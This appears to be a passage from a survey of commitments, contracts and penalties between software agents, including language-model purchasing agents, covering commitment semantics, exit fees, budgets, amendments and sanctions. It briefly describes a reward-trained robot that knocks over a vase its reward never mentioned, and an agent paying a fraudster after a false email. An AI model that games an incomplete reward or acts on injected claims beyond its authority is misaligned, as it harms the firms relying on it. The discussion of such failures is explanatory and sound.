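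Intentions still matter for predicting whether the parts will arrive. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, treat commitments as part of a state that agents share and goals as part of each agent's private state, and relate the two. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging Commitments and Goals in Agent Interaction*, turn earlier rules of this kind into templates for programmers. One of them tells an agent to adopt the goal of producing a result as soon as its commitment to that result becomes detached. A supplier would be wise to build its agent this way, though the buyer can't verify that it has. (Whether agents built on language models keep their word is an empirical question, which a later section covers.)

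### Singh's dispute with Castelfranchi

Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology into the field, agrees with Singh that a commitment is a social relationship and can't be reduced to mental states. Singh says they disagree about three things.

Castelfranchi and Singh disagree about whether the creditor has to accept a commitment before it exists. Castelfranchi thinks so, partly because an agent could otherwise "commit" to harming someone, which is really a threat. Singh replies that the target can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it, and that refusing to recognise it wouldn't stop a malicious agent. Because it requires acceptance, Castelfranchi's approach also has no name for what binds a supplier after it has made an offer and before the buyer has replied.

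In Singh's example, a professor who posts a letter offering a student a job is committed on posting it. If the letter gets lost, the professor may escape the commitment in practice, but anyone who finds the letter can prove that the commitment held. This is the least convincing part of the argument, since a buyer can hardly rely on an offer it never received. But Singh seems right about offers that do arrive, and if the parties want explicit acceptance, the nested form above can express it.

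Singh and Castelfranchi also disagree about leaving a commitment. Singh lets the debtor cancel at will and leaves the consequences to the context group, while Castelfranchi sees the process as more constrained. If the context group is a marketplace, it might excuse a merchant who cancels because a tsunami destroyed its factory, but punish one who cancels because the price has gone up. Singh accepts that this makes a lot depend on the marketplace, and says that a customer who joins a badly designed one has made a mistake.

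The remaining dispute is about how much commitments depend on agents' mental states. Castelfranchi ties commitments closely to patterns of beliefs, goals and intentions, and requires, for example, that the creditor wants the result. Singh accepts that the creditor usually wants it but doesn't make this part of the definition.

### Spheres of commitment

Singh uses the term "sphere of commitment" for a group together with its roles and the commitments that come with them. The marketplace and the purchasing firm are both examples. A group itself counts as an agent, so it can be a debtor or a creditor, and its membership can change without affecting what it owes.

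Spheres rely on commitments about other commitments, or metacommitments. For example, a seller might be committed to the marketplace to create a delivery commitment whenever it accepts an order. Singh identifies the norms of a society with its metacommitments. Not every habit of making commitments is a norm. A supplier that agrees to every request for a rush order may just have a generous policy, which it could drop without wronging anyone. But if the marketplace's "premium seller" role requires the same behaviour, the supplier owes it to the marketplace.

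Other metacommitments govern the operations. For example, a marketplace could let a buyer cancel its commitment to pay only if the supplier has cancelled its commitment to deliver. Singh's 1999 paper explains powers in the same way: an agent has the power to change another's commitments if the group is committed to making the change on request. A buyer can have a dishonest seller's claim struck out only because the marketplace has committed to striking out such claims when a buyer asks and proves its case.

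An agent can belong to several spheres, and their demands can conflict. In Singh's example, a manager whose son is on the staff may be unable to do what the manager's role requires. Some commitments that come with a role yield to those of another role, but others bind the agent until it gives up the role.

### Protocols that issue obligations

A designer can write a protocol that specifies what agents must do, so that they don't have to work it out from their commitments. Baldoni and colleagues describe an extension that supports such protocols in JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents. Each protocol is a diagram of steps, and each move from one step to the next carries an obligation to perform an action, send a message or notice an event. For the purchasing order, the protocol would oblige the buyer to order, then the supplier to deliver, then the buyer to inspect and finally pay.

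An agent that can't reason about commitments can still follow a protocol's steps, and an organisation that knows how it wants a job done can write those steps down. But the agents don't learn why they have to do something or what it means for the others, so they can only decide whether to obey. The steps may also be too rigid. For example, a buyer can't pay on delivery to get a discount unless the designer included that option.

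Commitments give agents much more freedom in how they interact. In the Azorus example, a buyer, a seller and a bank exchange only six types of message, but Chopra and colleagues count 658 ways to complete the interaction. A designer is unlikely to draw all of these by hand. Singh notes that software can translate a set of commitments into a step-by-step diagram for simpler agents, which covers more cases than most handmade diagrams but loses the flexibility of reasoning about the commitments themselves.

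Baldoni and colleagues present commitments as a complement to obligations, which seems fair. A fixed sequence is probably better for approving invoices inside the purchasing firm, but commitments fit better between the two firms because neither has the authority to issue obligations to the other.

### Promise theory

Promise theory goes further in this direction by assuming that every agent is autonomous and can promise only its own behaviour. Even soldiers can refuse an order, so a designer should treat all cooperation as voluntary. Mark Burgess developed the theory for managing large computer networks, where he found that rules about what a machine "must" do were a poor guide to what it would do.

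In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) define a promise roughly as an intention that an agent has made known to others. They use "commitment" for a private decision, which is close to the opposite of Singh's meaning. They accept that a promise may create an obligation, but deny that the promise consists of that obligation. They also argue that promises are easier to keep consistent than obligations, because an agent makes all its own promises and can check them for conflicts, whereas its obligations can come from many uncoordinated sources.

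If agents can promise only their own behaviour, the purchasing order has to be written differently. When a carrier drives the lorry, the supplier can't promise that the parts will arrive. It can promise to hand them over by day 8, the carrier can promise to bring them by day 10, and the buyer can promise to have someone at the loading dock. Writing out each promise is tedious, but it shows where a plan depends on something that nobody has promised. Under Singh's approach, the supplier can instead commit to the parts arriving and arrange the rest itself, so the buyer has one party to hold responsible.

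The two approaches also differ on what happens afterwards. In Bergstra and Burgess (2014), *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, a promise ends when the promiser keeps, breaks or withdraws it, or when it goes out of date. Commitments end in much the same ways. But each observer judges for itself whether the promiser kept the promise, and there are no penalties. A disappointed observer trusts the promiser less next time.

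That works well for a network of servers, where a machine that keeps failing can get less work, but it is less satisfactory for a sale. If 98 of the 100 parts arrive, the supplier may consider its promise kept and the buyer may not, and promise theory provides no way to settle whether the buyer owes 1,000 euros. The point about consistency doesn't help the buyer much either, because a supplier that has promised the same 100 parts to two customers may be the only one who can see the conflict.

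### When two agents disagree about what is owed

Commitments have a similar problem, because each agent works out which commitments are in force from the messages it has seen. Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer just as the buyer sends its order. The buyer ordered before the withdrawal reached it, so it expects 100 parts, but the supplier received the order after withdrawing, so it thinks it owes nothing. Both agents have worked correctly, and neither will notice the disagreement until the parts fail to arrive.

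Chopra and Singh call two agents misaligned only if a creditor relies on a commitment that the debtor doesn't recognise. They regard the reverse case, in which only the debtor believes the commitment exists, as harmless. That is a little optimistic, since a supplier that wrongly believes it owes a delivery may ship 100 parts that nobody wants.

An obvious remedy is to make each agent wait for an acknowledgement before a change takes effect. Chopra and Singh reject it because a debtor would then need the creditor's approval even to cancel. They propose rules that agents can follow without waiting:

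- The parties decide in advance whether an order or a cancellation wins if the two cross. If the order wins, the supplier must create its commitment again when the order arrives. If the cancellation wins, the buyer must release the supplier.
- An agent that learns of an important event must pass it on. The creditor reports that a condition has come true, and the debtor reports that it has produced the result.
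- Repeating an offer that the buyer has already rejected has no effect. A supplier that wants to make the same offer again has to give it a new order number.

They prove that agents which follow the full set of rules agree whenever no messages are in transit, provided that every message arrives and that messages from one agent to another arrive in order. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized commitment alignment*, prove that agents can make progress toward agreement if messages arrive eventually. Neither result prevents cheating. If orders take priority over cancellations, a buyer could read the cancellation, send an order anyway and claim that the messages crossed. A marketplace that records when each message arrives could catch this.

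Agents can also disagree because they understand the same message differently. Singh points out that a price quote on a stock market only reports the last known price, while in ordinary commerce it can be an offer. Such an offer might last 30 days between businesses or a minute for an airline ticket. A purchasing agent that treats a supplier's "1,000 euros" as an offer could place an order that the supplier doesn't feel bound by. In *Commitment Alignment*, Chopra proposes a procedure that checks whether two agents' interfaces are compatible, which would let firms find such differences before they trade.

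Later work uses message protocols to keep agents in agreement. *Tosca* (2017) presents a method for automatically turning a set of commitments into a message protocol that keeps the agents aligned. Azorus combines commitments with a protocol that rules out meaningless messages, such as a refund for a payment never made, and it needs no central record. Chopra and colleagues built a working version of Azorus but evaluated it conceptually, so their results don't show how often two firms' agents would still disagree in everyday trade.

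## Drawing up contracts for delegated work

In the example so far, the purchasing order began with an offer from one supplier. In practice, the firm has to choose among several suppliers, and the contract has to cover leaving the deal, changing it, and unforeseen events.

### Choosing who gets the work

The classic procedure is the Contract Net, which Smith designed for networks of cooperating processors. A "manager" agent hands out a task, and a "contractor" agent takes it on. The manager starts by broadcasting an announcement with four parts.

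| Part of the announcement | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|
| Who may bid | Approved suppliers that can deliver within 10 days |
| A short description of the task | 100 steel machine parts |
| What a bid must contain | Price, delivery date and number of parts in stock |
| Deadline for bids | Noon tomorrow |

Suppliers that don't qualify don't reply, and the others send only the information the manager asked for. Each supplier ranks the announcements it has received and, when it has capacity, bids on the one it ranks highest. The manager ranks the bids. It can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait for the deadline and take the best one. The contractor can split up the job and announce the pieces itself, so a supplier that wins the order becomes a manager when it looks for a carrier.

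Managers and contractors both choose whom to work with, and they can use different criteria. Smith demonstrated this with a simulated network that tracked vehicle traffic. The managers were nodes that could process data but had no sensors, and they selected contractors to get a good mix of sensor types spread across their area. The sensor nodes selected managers by distance, because communication was less reliable over long distances. Each sensor node waited until just before the bidding deadline of the nearest manager it had heard from, then bid. The network organised itself this way without a central controller.

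If nobody bids, the manager can ask for immediate replies explaining why. If every supplier is busy, the firm can announce the order again later. If none qualifies, it should relax its requirements. If they all have more attractive work, Smith's manager waits, though a firm could also offer more money.

The Contract Net doesn't specify how the manager should compare bids. If one supplier asks 1,000 euros for delivery in 10 days and another asks 1,100 for delivery in 4, the firm has to decide whether getting the goods six days sooner is worth the extra 100 euros. Smith leaves such rankings to the user. He also argues that a single priority number is not enough for contractors to rank tasks, because agents may disagree about what matters and importance may have several dimensions.

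Bids are binding, and an agent can have several outstanding at once, so it may win more contracts than it can handle. Smith's system puts them in a queue. Queuing slows cooperating processors somewhat, but a supplier that has only 100 parts in stock and wins two orders for them will be late for one of its customers. Smith considered letting agents refuse an award but decided against it because refusals would require extra messages.

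The manager can also cancel at any time without owing anything, even when the contractor has done half the work. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that this was acceptable only because the contractor did not count its wasted effort as a loss, as a supplier with its own costs would.

### Leaving a contract for a fee

Sandholm and Lesser propose a contract that names the work, the price and an exit fee for each party. Either party can leave without giving a reason by paying its fee to the other. They call this a levelled commitment contract, because a higher fee means a stronger commitment. Fees can range from zero, which leaves both parties free, to an amount high enough to bind them completely.

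Suppose the supplier expects to earn 100 euros from the order and can take only one job. If it leaves, the buyer loses 90 euros finding the parts elsewhere at short notice. Then another customer offers the supplier a better job. The table compares two possible offers and fees, in euros.

| | New job earns 260, fee is 120 | New job earns 160, fee is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier earns by staying | 100 | 100 |
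| Supplier earns by leaving | 260 − 120 = 140 | 160 − 50 = 110 |
| Supplier's gain from leaving | 40 | 10 |
| Buyer's gain | 120 − 90 = 30 | 50 − 90 = −40 |
| Joint gain | 70 | −30 |

The supplier leaves in both cases, because it considers only its own earnings. If the new job pays 260 euros, both parties are better off. If it pays 160 euros, the supplier gains 10 and the buyer loses 40, so their combined result would have been better if the supplier had stayed.

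The fee affects whether the supplier leaves, but not the parties' joint gain once it has left, because the fee only moves money between them. Leaving raises their joint gain if the new job earns more than 190 euros, which is the supplier's 100 plus the buyer's 90. A fee of 90, equal to the buyer's loss, would make the supplier leave in exactly those cases. If the fee were 170, the supplier would turn down even the 260-euro job, and the parties would miss out on a further joint gain of 70. The right fee therefore depends on the buyer's loss, which the buyer may be tempted to exaggerate.

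This assumes that the supplier decides without considering what the buyer will do. If the buyer leaves first, the supplier is free without paying and collects the buyer's fee. Each party therefore has a reason to wait for the other to leave first, and they may stay in a contract that both want to leave.

Sandholm and Lesser calculate how long a party should hold out. Suppose the supplier has to declare its decision first. Let *x* be what its outside offer pays, *P* the contract price, *s* the supplier's fee, *b* the buyer's fee and *q* the probability that the buyer will leave. If the supplier leaves, it gets *x* − *s*. If it stays, it gets *x* + *b* with probability *q* and *P* otherwise. Leaving is better if

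*x* − *s* > *q*(*x* + *b*) + (1 − *q*)*P*,

which is the same as

*x* > *P* + (*s* + *qb*) / (1 − *q*).

In one example, the price is 52.5, the supplier's fee for leaving is 20, the buyer's is 30, and the buyer leaves with probability 0.225. A supplier that ignored the buyer's plans would leave for any offer above 72.5, while a strategic supplier would leave only for an offer above 87.

The contract is still worth signing in this example, even though no fully binding contract would be. The buyer could find a price anywhere between 0 and 100 elsewhere, or 50 on average, so it won't commit to paying more than 50. The supplier's outside offers range from 0 to 110 and average 55, so it won't commit to accepting less than 55. With exit fees, the contract at 52.5 costs the buyer about 46 on average and brings the supplier about 62, including fees. Each party can leave for an unusually good outside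 offer but otherwise has the contract to fall back on.

Sandholm and Lesser also prove that exit fees can often improve a binding contract that both parties would have accepted. Some contract with exit fees gives both parties a better expected result if the buyer might find a price below the supplier's average outside offer and the supplier's offers have an upper limit. The same is true if the supplier might find an offer above the buyer's average outside price and the buyer's prices have a lower limit.

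The proofs assume that the parties care only about average earnings, that their outside offers are independent, and that both know the odds of each offer. The last assumption is doubtful for two firms that hide their other business from each other. Wrong beliefs do less harm if only one party expects outside offers, since the other party's mistakes then don't affect its earnings.

Exit fees also help with a problem in the Contract Net, where a supplier can win two orders but be unable to fill both. The supplier can keep one order and pay to leave the other. It can even bid on a rough estimate, do the careful calculation only if it wins, and leave if the job turns out to be bad.

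Sandholm and Lesser advise the parties to set the fees themselves when they sign, because a marketplace's operator can't know what each deal is worth. They also suggest fees that rise over time, which stop agents from endlessly leaving and signing again. In the purchasing example, the supplier's fee might rise from 20 euros on day 1 to 90 on day 8, to protect a buyer that has begun to plan around the delivery. If neither party wants to declare its decision first, each can send it encrypted and release the key once it has the other's message.

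### Paying agents to cooperate

An exit fee covers a party that leaves openly, but a party can also stay and cheat. Suppose the supplier can send sound parts or cheap ones, and the buyer can pay in full or invent complaints to hold money back. If both are honest, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both get 1 instead of 3.

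In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study contracts that change these incentives for agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a set of payments between the agents, which depend on what each agent does and always add up to zero. If all the others accept, the payments apply automatically, and if anyone refuses, the game goes ahead without payments. The agents can still take any action they like.

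In the dilemma above, the contract could require a party that cheats alone to transfer an amount *t* to the honest one. The table lists the supplier's payoff first.

| | Buyer is honest | Buyer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is honest | 3, 3 | *t*, 5 − *t* |
| Supplier cheats | 5 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If the buyer is honest, the supplier gets 3 for honesty and 5 − *t* for cheating, so honesty is better when *t* is above 2. If the buyer cheats, the supplier gets *t* for honesty and 1 for cheating, so honesty is better when *t* is above 1. Any transfer above 2 therefore makes honesty the best choice whatever the other party does. Both parties have a reason to sign, since each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

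Agreeing to the payments in advance matters. Other researchers let agents reward each other freely during a game, but proved that this cannot change which outcomes are stable, because a selfish agent gains nothing by giving.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind can solve every social dilemma that meets certain conditions:

- Every agent can see the full state of the game, and the contract can refer to everyone's actions.
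- One fixed agent makes the proposals, and the others can only accept or refuse.
- The agents can write any contract they like, with transfers as large as anything an agent could earn in the whole game.
- Nobody can avoid a transfer once the contract is in force.
- Each agent acts in its own best interest at every point of the game, so nobody makes threats it wouldn't carry out.

Under these conditions, every stable outcome gives the agents the highest total reward they could reach. In the dilemma, for example, honest dealing produces a total of 6, and the party that didn't propose the contract can always get 1 by refusing, so the proposer can get at most 5. It can get exactly 5 with a contract that punishes any cheating heavily and charges the other party 2 for signing. The other party then keeps 3 − 2 = 1, which is no worse than refusing. The proposer has no reason to suggest a contract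 that leads to a smaller total, because it would get less.

The same argument shows that the proposer takes the entire gain from cooperation. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that this is unfair in many settings. A designer could limit the size of the transfers, but that might reduce the total gain. Letting several agents take turns proposing doesn't reliably help either, because an agent can use its own contract to strengthen its position before the next proposal, which may also reduce the total gain.

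The condition about seeing everyone's actions is the hardest for the purchasing firm to meet, because the firm can't watch the supplier make the parts. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can rely on results alone if every deviation leads to a visibly different result. That would cover parts of the wrong size, which the firm can measure, but not a weak weld that takes a year to fail.

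Their experiments used five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, but the apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, which earns nothing. The contract let one agent offer to transfer reward to the others for each piece of waste they removed. In another game, slow cars held up an ambulance that lost 100 points for every step of delay, while each car lost only 1. The ambulance could transfer reward to the cars for staying behind it.

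In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts cooperated fully at every group size, while agents that trained separately did not, with or without the ability to give gifts. Standard training was less successful in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the agents settled on a contract before they had learned how to behave under it. The researchers therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. In nearly all of the more complex games, agents trained this way did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent game with so many apples that it hardly posed a dilemma.

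The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only one number, such as the price per piece of waste. The experiments therefore tested whether agents could find a good price once the researchers had decided what to pay for. In a real purchase, deciding what to pay for may well be harder than finding a good price.

### Budgets that subcontractors share

The purchasing agent may delegate parts of its job to helper agents, for example one that searches for suppliers, one that checks references and one that writes the order. Ye and Tan designed their agent contracts with such arrangements in mind. Besides its resource limits and success criteria, each contract lists what the agent receives, what it must deliver, which tools it may use and what ends the contract early.

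Their main rule for subcontracts is that the budgets an agent hands out may not add up to more than its own. Without it, the purchasing agent could give three helpers a spending limit of 4,000 euros each. Each limit is within the firm's 10,000 euros a month, but together the helpers could spend 12,000.

Ye and Tan mostly apply the rule to tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and providers charge for. They recommend keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning whatever a helper doesn't use to a common pool. With 100,000 tokens, the purchasing agent could hold back 10,000 and give each helper 30,000. If the search uses only 18,000, the remaining 12,000 return to the pool for the other helpers.

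When an agent hands out budgets, software can check them exactly. Token use is harder to control, because the system can't count the tokens used by a model call until the call ends. It can refuse the next call but can't stop a large one halfway. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. A limit on money is easier to keep, since the agent can check the price of an order before placing it.

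Ye and Tan tested a contract on two agents, one that wrote code and one that reviewed it. The agents worked on 70 programming problems twice, once with the contract and once without. The contract gave them 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on what they had used. Without it they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Ye and Tan report that average token use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606.

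The agents also solved fewer problems under the contract, 52.9% compared with 60.0%. This difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token limit probably explains little of the reduction in token use, because a typical run under the contract used far fewer than 50,000 tokens. The limit on rounds and the regular updates are more likely causes, but the experiment changed everything at once, so it can't separate their effects. The contract did prevent extreme cases. Token use varied enormously without it, which suggests that a few runaway attempts accounted for much of the total.

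Ye and Tan also compared two kinds of contract on 50 logic puzzles. The "urgent" contract allowed no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, while the "balanced" one allowed moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. The success rate was 70% under the urgent contract and 86% under the balanced one, but agents used 75% more tokens under the balanced contract. Under the urgent contract, 26% of attempts ran out of time, so the time limit probably caused most of its failures. The result is stronger evidence that tight limits hurt performance than that contracts improve it. All these tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

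### Changing the terms midway

Suppose a road closes on day 8, and the 100 parts can't arrive before day 13. The supplier proposes a new date, and the two agents start to discuss routes and freight costs. They can easily overlook the buyer's commitment to pay within 5 days of acceptance, because it is still conditional and so neither late nor in dispute. If a new contract replaces the old one and doesn't mention payment, the supplier may assume that the old terms still apply while the buyer's software finds no obligation to pay.

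Wang and colleagues designed their collaboration contracts to prevent this. The software keeps a ledger of every open commitment, including those whose conditions have not come true. An amendment must deal with each one, and the party proposing it can't remove any from the ledger. The amendment can carry a commitment over unchanged, record that the debtor has met or broken it, excuse the debtor under a rule in the contract, or record that the creditor has waived it. For the purchasing order, with an added refund for lateness, the result might look like this.

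| Commitment | State on day 8 | Treatment in the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers 100 parts by day 10 | Due in 2 days | The buyer waives it, and the supplier commits to day 13 |
| The buyer pays 1,000 euros within 5 days of acceptance | Not triggered | Carries over unchanged |
| The supplier refunds 50 euros if the parts arrive after day 10 | Not triggered | The buyer waives it, and the supplier commits to the same refund after day 13 |

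As with the original contract, every firm whose rights or duties change must confirm the same text, and changing any word cancels earlier confirmations. The software makes all the changes together or none, and the old contract applies until they take effect. If the parties can't agree, the deadline stays at day 10, and the supplier will be late.

Many changes don't need an amendment. The carrier can take another road if it still arrives on time. The original contract could also let the supplier extend the deadline by two days, without negotiating, after a confirmed road closure, though two days would not be enough here.

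Wang and colleagues tested the safeguard with language-model agents in simulated trade. In 50 cases built around an omitted commitment, the mistake the safeguard was designed for, the agents reached the correct outcome 74% of the time when the software took its list from the ledger and 32% of the time when it accepted the proposer's list. In 50 ordinary cases, the rate was 60% either way. The safeguard did more than block bad amendments at the end. In most of the cases where only the agents with the safeguard succeeded, the agents without it had already got stuck in loops or given up.

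The evidence on untriggered commitments is weaker. Wang and colleagues also tested a separate safeguard that keeps such commitments on the list. The agents reached the correct outcome in 1 of 50 targeted cases with the safeguard and in 10 of 50 without it. The records from that test are not detailed enough to explain the difference. In a follow-up of 40 runs, none reached the correct outcome, with or without the safeguard. The agents had asked the buyer to confirm a new freight charge, although most of their proposals named the logistics firm as the creditor. The simulated firms issued each confirmation only once, so the agents could not correct the mistake. A firm that adopts such a system should let its agents withdraw a faulty request and try again.

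Getting every firm to confirm the same text was also difficult. In a larger comparison of two versions of the software on 477 cases, the agents reached a correct result in only about 11% of cases with either version. In more than 90% of cases, they never attempted the action the case was meant to test. They often tried to put a contract into force before all the confirmations had arrived.

Wang and colleagues recorded one complete run, in which three agents agreed on an order for 75 units, amended it after a road closure, and delivered and paid for everything. They had kept developing the system until a run succeeded, so this is little evidence of how often it would work. The original contract came into force one time step before its delivery deadline, although transport took two steps. The software had checked that the deadline was in the future but not that anyone could meet it. The first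 delivery was late, and the buyer formally waived the delay in the amendment. Before signing a contract, a purchasing agent should check that its supplier can meet the deadline.

### What the contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. In practice, all contracts between firms are incomplete. Sandholm and Lesser give three reasons why listing every possible event would fail. The parties don't know all the events in advance, the combinations of events multiply until the list is unmanageable, and some events are visible to only one party, which may lie about them. For example, a supplier that would owe less after a machine breakdown has a reason to report one falsely.

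With exit fees, a contract doesn't have to list events in advance, because a party can leave for any reason and nobody has to verify the reason. Amendments let the parties deal with an event after it happens. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues assumes that the contract can attach a payment to every possible state and action, so it applies only where incompleteness isn't a problem.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that instructions to an AI system are incomplete in the same way. In one of their examples, designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the employment contract didn't mention it, because law, custom and shared expectations supply the missing term.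 Since designers will never write complete instructions, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on systems that can find and use such implied terms.

The comparison is a persuasive account of why short contracts work between people, but it is less helpful when two firms' agents fill the same gap differently. Suppose the 100 parts arrive on day 9 with the right dimensions but covered in a protective grease that takes a day to remove. The order has no term about grease. The supplier's agent may treat it as normal in the trade, while the buyer's agent treats it as a defect and refuses the parts, so the payment never falls due.

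The firms can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to fill gaps in the order. The order could state that the marketplace's rules on packing and condition apply wherever it leaves something out. If those rules don't mention grease either, the order could require the purchasing agent to ask a named manager before rejecting the delivery.

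## Preventing, detecting and punishing violations

After two firms' agents agree on every term of an order, one of them can still break the agreement. The other side can guard against this by making the violation impossible or by detecting and penalizing it.

### Regimentation and sanctions

A bank's software can refuse every transfer that would overdraw an account, so the bank needs no penalty for such transfers. But the bank can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because that happens outside its system. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, uses this example to distinguish what a system can regiment from what it can only regulate.

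In the purchasing example, the firm can build its ordering software to block any order above the remaining budget, but it can't make the supplier's factory deliver 100 parts by day 10. Noriega and colleagues consider regimentation "out of the question" in commerce, since nobody can force a seller to ship or a buyer to pay. That claim is a little too strong, because an escrow service that holds the buyer's money can at least stop the buyer from keeping both the money and the goods.

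Regimentation is the better choice for harm that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a fraudster. It also works on an agent that doesn't care about penalties. But its designer has to foresee every case in which the action should go ahead. Sanctions reach beyond the software and leave room for judgement, but they depend on more steps. In the ocean research project that Singh describes, a member harmed by a breach has to notice it and complain. The project then has to identify the responsible party and decide whether that party is to blame before it can order the party to replace a damaged instrument or retract a publication, or close the party's account.

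### The case for leaving violations possible

The best argument for sanctions is Singh's case of a researcher who broke a ban on publishing joint results. The researcher warned the press of an algae bloom that the public couldn't see because it was beneath the surface of a bay, and the project excused the violation.

If software had been able to block the report, the public would have received the warning late or not at all. The people who wrote the ban had not thought of this emergency, and no list of exceptions would cover every one. Sanctions let someone decide on an exception afterwards, when the facts are known. The project needs some discretion to do this, since an automatic fine would have punished the researcher too.

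However, the argument assumes that whoever breaks the rule can recognise a real emergency and expects to answer for the decision. A purchasing agent might send 9,000 euros to an unapproved supplier because an email falsely claimed that production was about to stop. A review would come too late to recover the money. The algae case is therefore a stronger argument for letting people override a rule than for letting software agents do so.

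### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the supplier gains 300 euros by delivering late, because it can serve a more profitable customer first. The marketplace fines late suppliers, but it detects only a quarter of late deliveries because most buyers don't report them. Let *g* be the gain, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the penalty. A supplier that cares only about its average earnings will deliver on time if

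*pF* > *g*, or *F* > *g* / *p*.

The penalty must therefore exceed 300 / 0.25 = 1,200 euros, which is more than the price of the order. If the marketplace's rules cap penalties at 1,000 euros, it has to detect more than 300 / 1,000 = 30% of late deliveries.

| Late deliveries detected | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 euros |
| 25% | 1,200 euros |
| 30% | 1,000 euros |
| 60% | 500 euros |
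| 100% | 300 euros |

This assumes that a supplier keeps its 300 euros even when the marketplace catches it. If the marketplace also takes back the gain, the supplier profits only in the three quarters of cases that go undetected. Its average gain is then 225 euros, and a penalty above 900 is enough.

Better detection can replace a larger penalty, and late delivery should be easy to detect. If every carrier sent its receipts to the marketplace, the marketplace could compare the dates itself, and any penalty above 300 euros would be enough. Hidden defects, such as a weak weld, are much harder to detect.

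Large penalties may also lead cautious suppliers to refuse to sign, because a supplier delayed by a closed road has to pay as well. *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting* (Lopes Cardoso, 2010) reviews economic research on how large penalties should be. When the authorities punish every violation, the penalty should equal the harm done if the parties don't mind risk, and should usually be lower if they dislike it. The exit fee in the previous section likewise worked best when it equalled the buyer's loss. If lateness costs the buyer only 90 euros and gains the supplier 300, the two firms are better off with a late delivery and fair compensation than with a penalty that prevents the delay.

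Lopes Cardoso distinguishes payments that compensate the victim, such as the 50-euro refund for late parts in the amended order, from fines that discourage future violations, such as the marketplace's. Damage to a supplier's reputation can also discourage violations, but only if other buyers can find out about them.

### A simulation of fines that adjust

Marketplace operators rarely know what members gain from violations, so they can't calculate the right fine in advance. Lopes Cardoso simulated an institution that adjusts its fines in response to agents' behaviour. Over 1,000 rounds, 10,000 agents could sign contracts in which fulfilling or violating one duty triggered the next. Fulfilling a duty cost an agent 10 units and gave the other party 12.

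Each agent had randomly assigned levels of risk tolerance and social awareness. Risk tolerance determined the highest fine an agent would accept when it signed a contract, and social awareness determined how much it would give up to fulfil its duties. An agent at the midpoint of both scales would sign a contract with fines of up to 10, and would fulfil a duty that cost 10 even without a fine.

Every fine started at zero. After each round, the institution raised a duty's fine by 0.1 if too many agents had broken that duty, and otherwise lowered it by 0.01. The number of violators it tolerated depended on how many agents had faced the duty, but was never more than 10% of the population.

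The fines eventually stabilized in every combination of contract and agent strategy that Lopes Cardoso tested. Agents that planned further ahead found more ways to profit from breaking their contracts, so the institution needed higher fines. Cautious agents then signed fewer contracts. Populations with more social awareness needed lower fines.

One contract gave each party a main duty and a fallback duty that applied if it broke the main one, such as a supplier's duty to pay a refund if it fails to deliver. Agents that expected their partners to act selfishly at first broke both kinds of duty. Once the fines for ignoring the fallback duties were high enough, the agents stopped breaking the main duties too, and the fines for breaking the main duties fell to zero. A marketplace may therefore not need to fine late suppliers if the agreed refund is large enough and the marketplace reliably punishes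 suppliers that refuse to pay it.

The simulated institution had some large advantages over a real marketplace. It detected every violation, enforcement cost nothing, and no agent could escape a fine, which a deposit paid on joining could ensure. The agents' contract partners also kept their word every time. The simulation therefore doesn't cover a marketplace that detects one late delivery in four. Larger fines also require larger deposits, which some suppliers can't afford.

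### Agents with nothing to lose

Financial penalties deter parties that would mind losing the money. But a supplier might start a language-model agent to handle a single order and then shut it down, and such an agent owns nothing and has no future customers to lose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) adds that making an agent legally answerable for a breach would not by itself give it a reason to care.

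The natural reply, from Noriega and colleagues, is that an agent in commerce represents a person or a firm, which bears the consequences of what the agent does. They compare the agent to an accountant who prepares a business's tax filing. The business owner has to comply with the rules and bears the consequences of breaking them, even if the accountant did all the work. In the purchasing example, the supplier, which chose and instructed the agent, pays the 1,200 euros.

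This reply is convincing as long as the marketplace knows whom each agent represents and can collect from them. (A later section covers who is legally liable.) The penalty gives the supplier a reason to choose a more reliable agent or restrict the one it has, but it doesn't influence the agent while it is deciding whether to send a message. Penalties between firms therefore work best together with preventive controls inside each firm.

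### Institutions that admit only permitted messages

Electronic institutions, which define agents' roles and the messages they may send, are an early form of prevention. In the classic design, agents communicate only through the institution. Each agent has a "governor", a program that passes its messages to other agents only if the agent's role and the current stage of the conversation allow them.

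Suppose a supplier tries to withdraw its offer after the buyer has ordered. The governor doesn't pass on the withdrawal, so the commitment stands.

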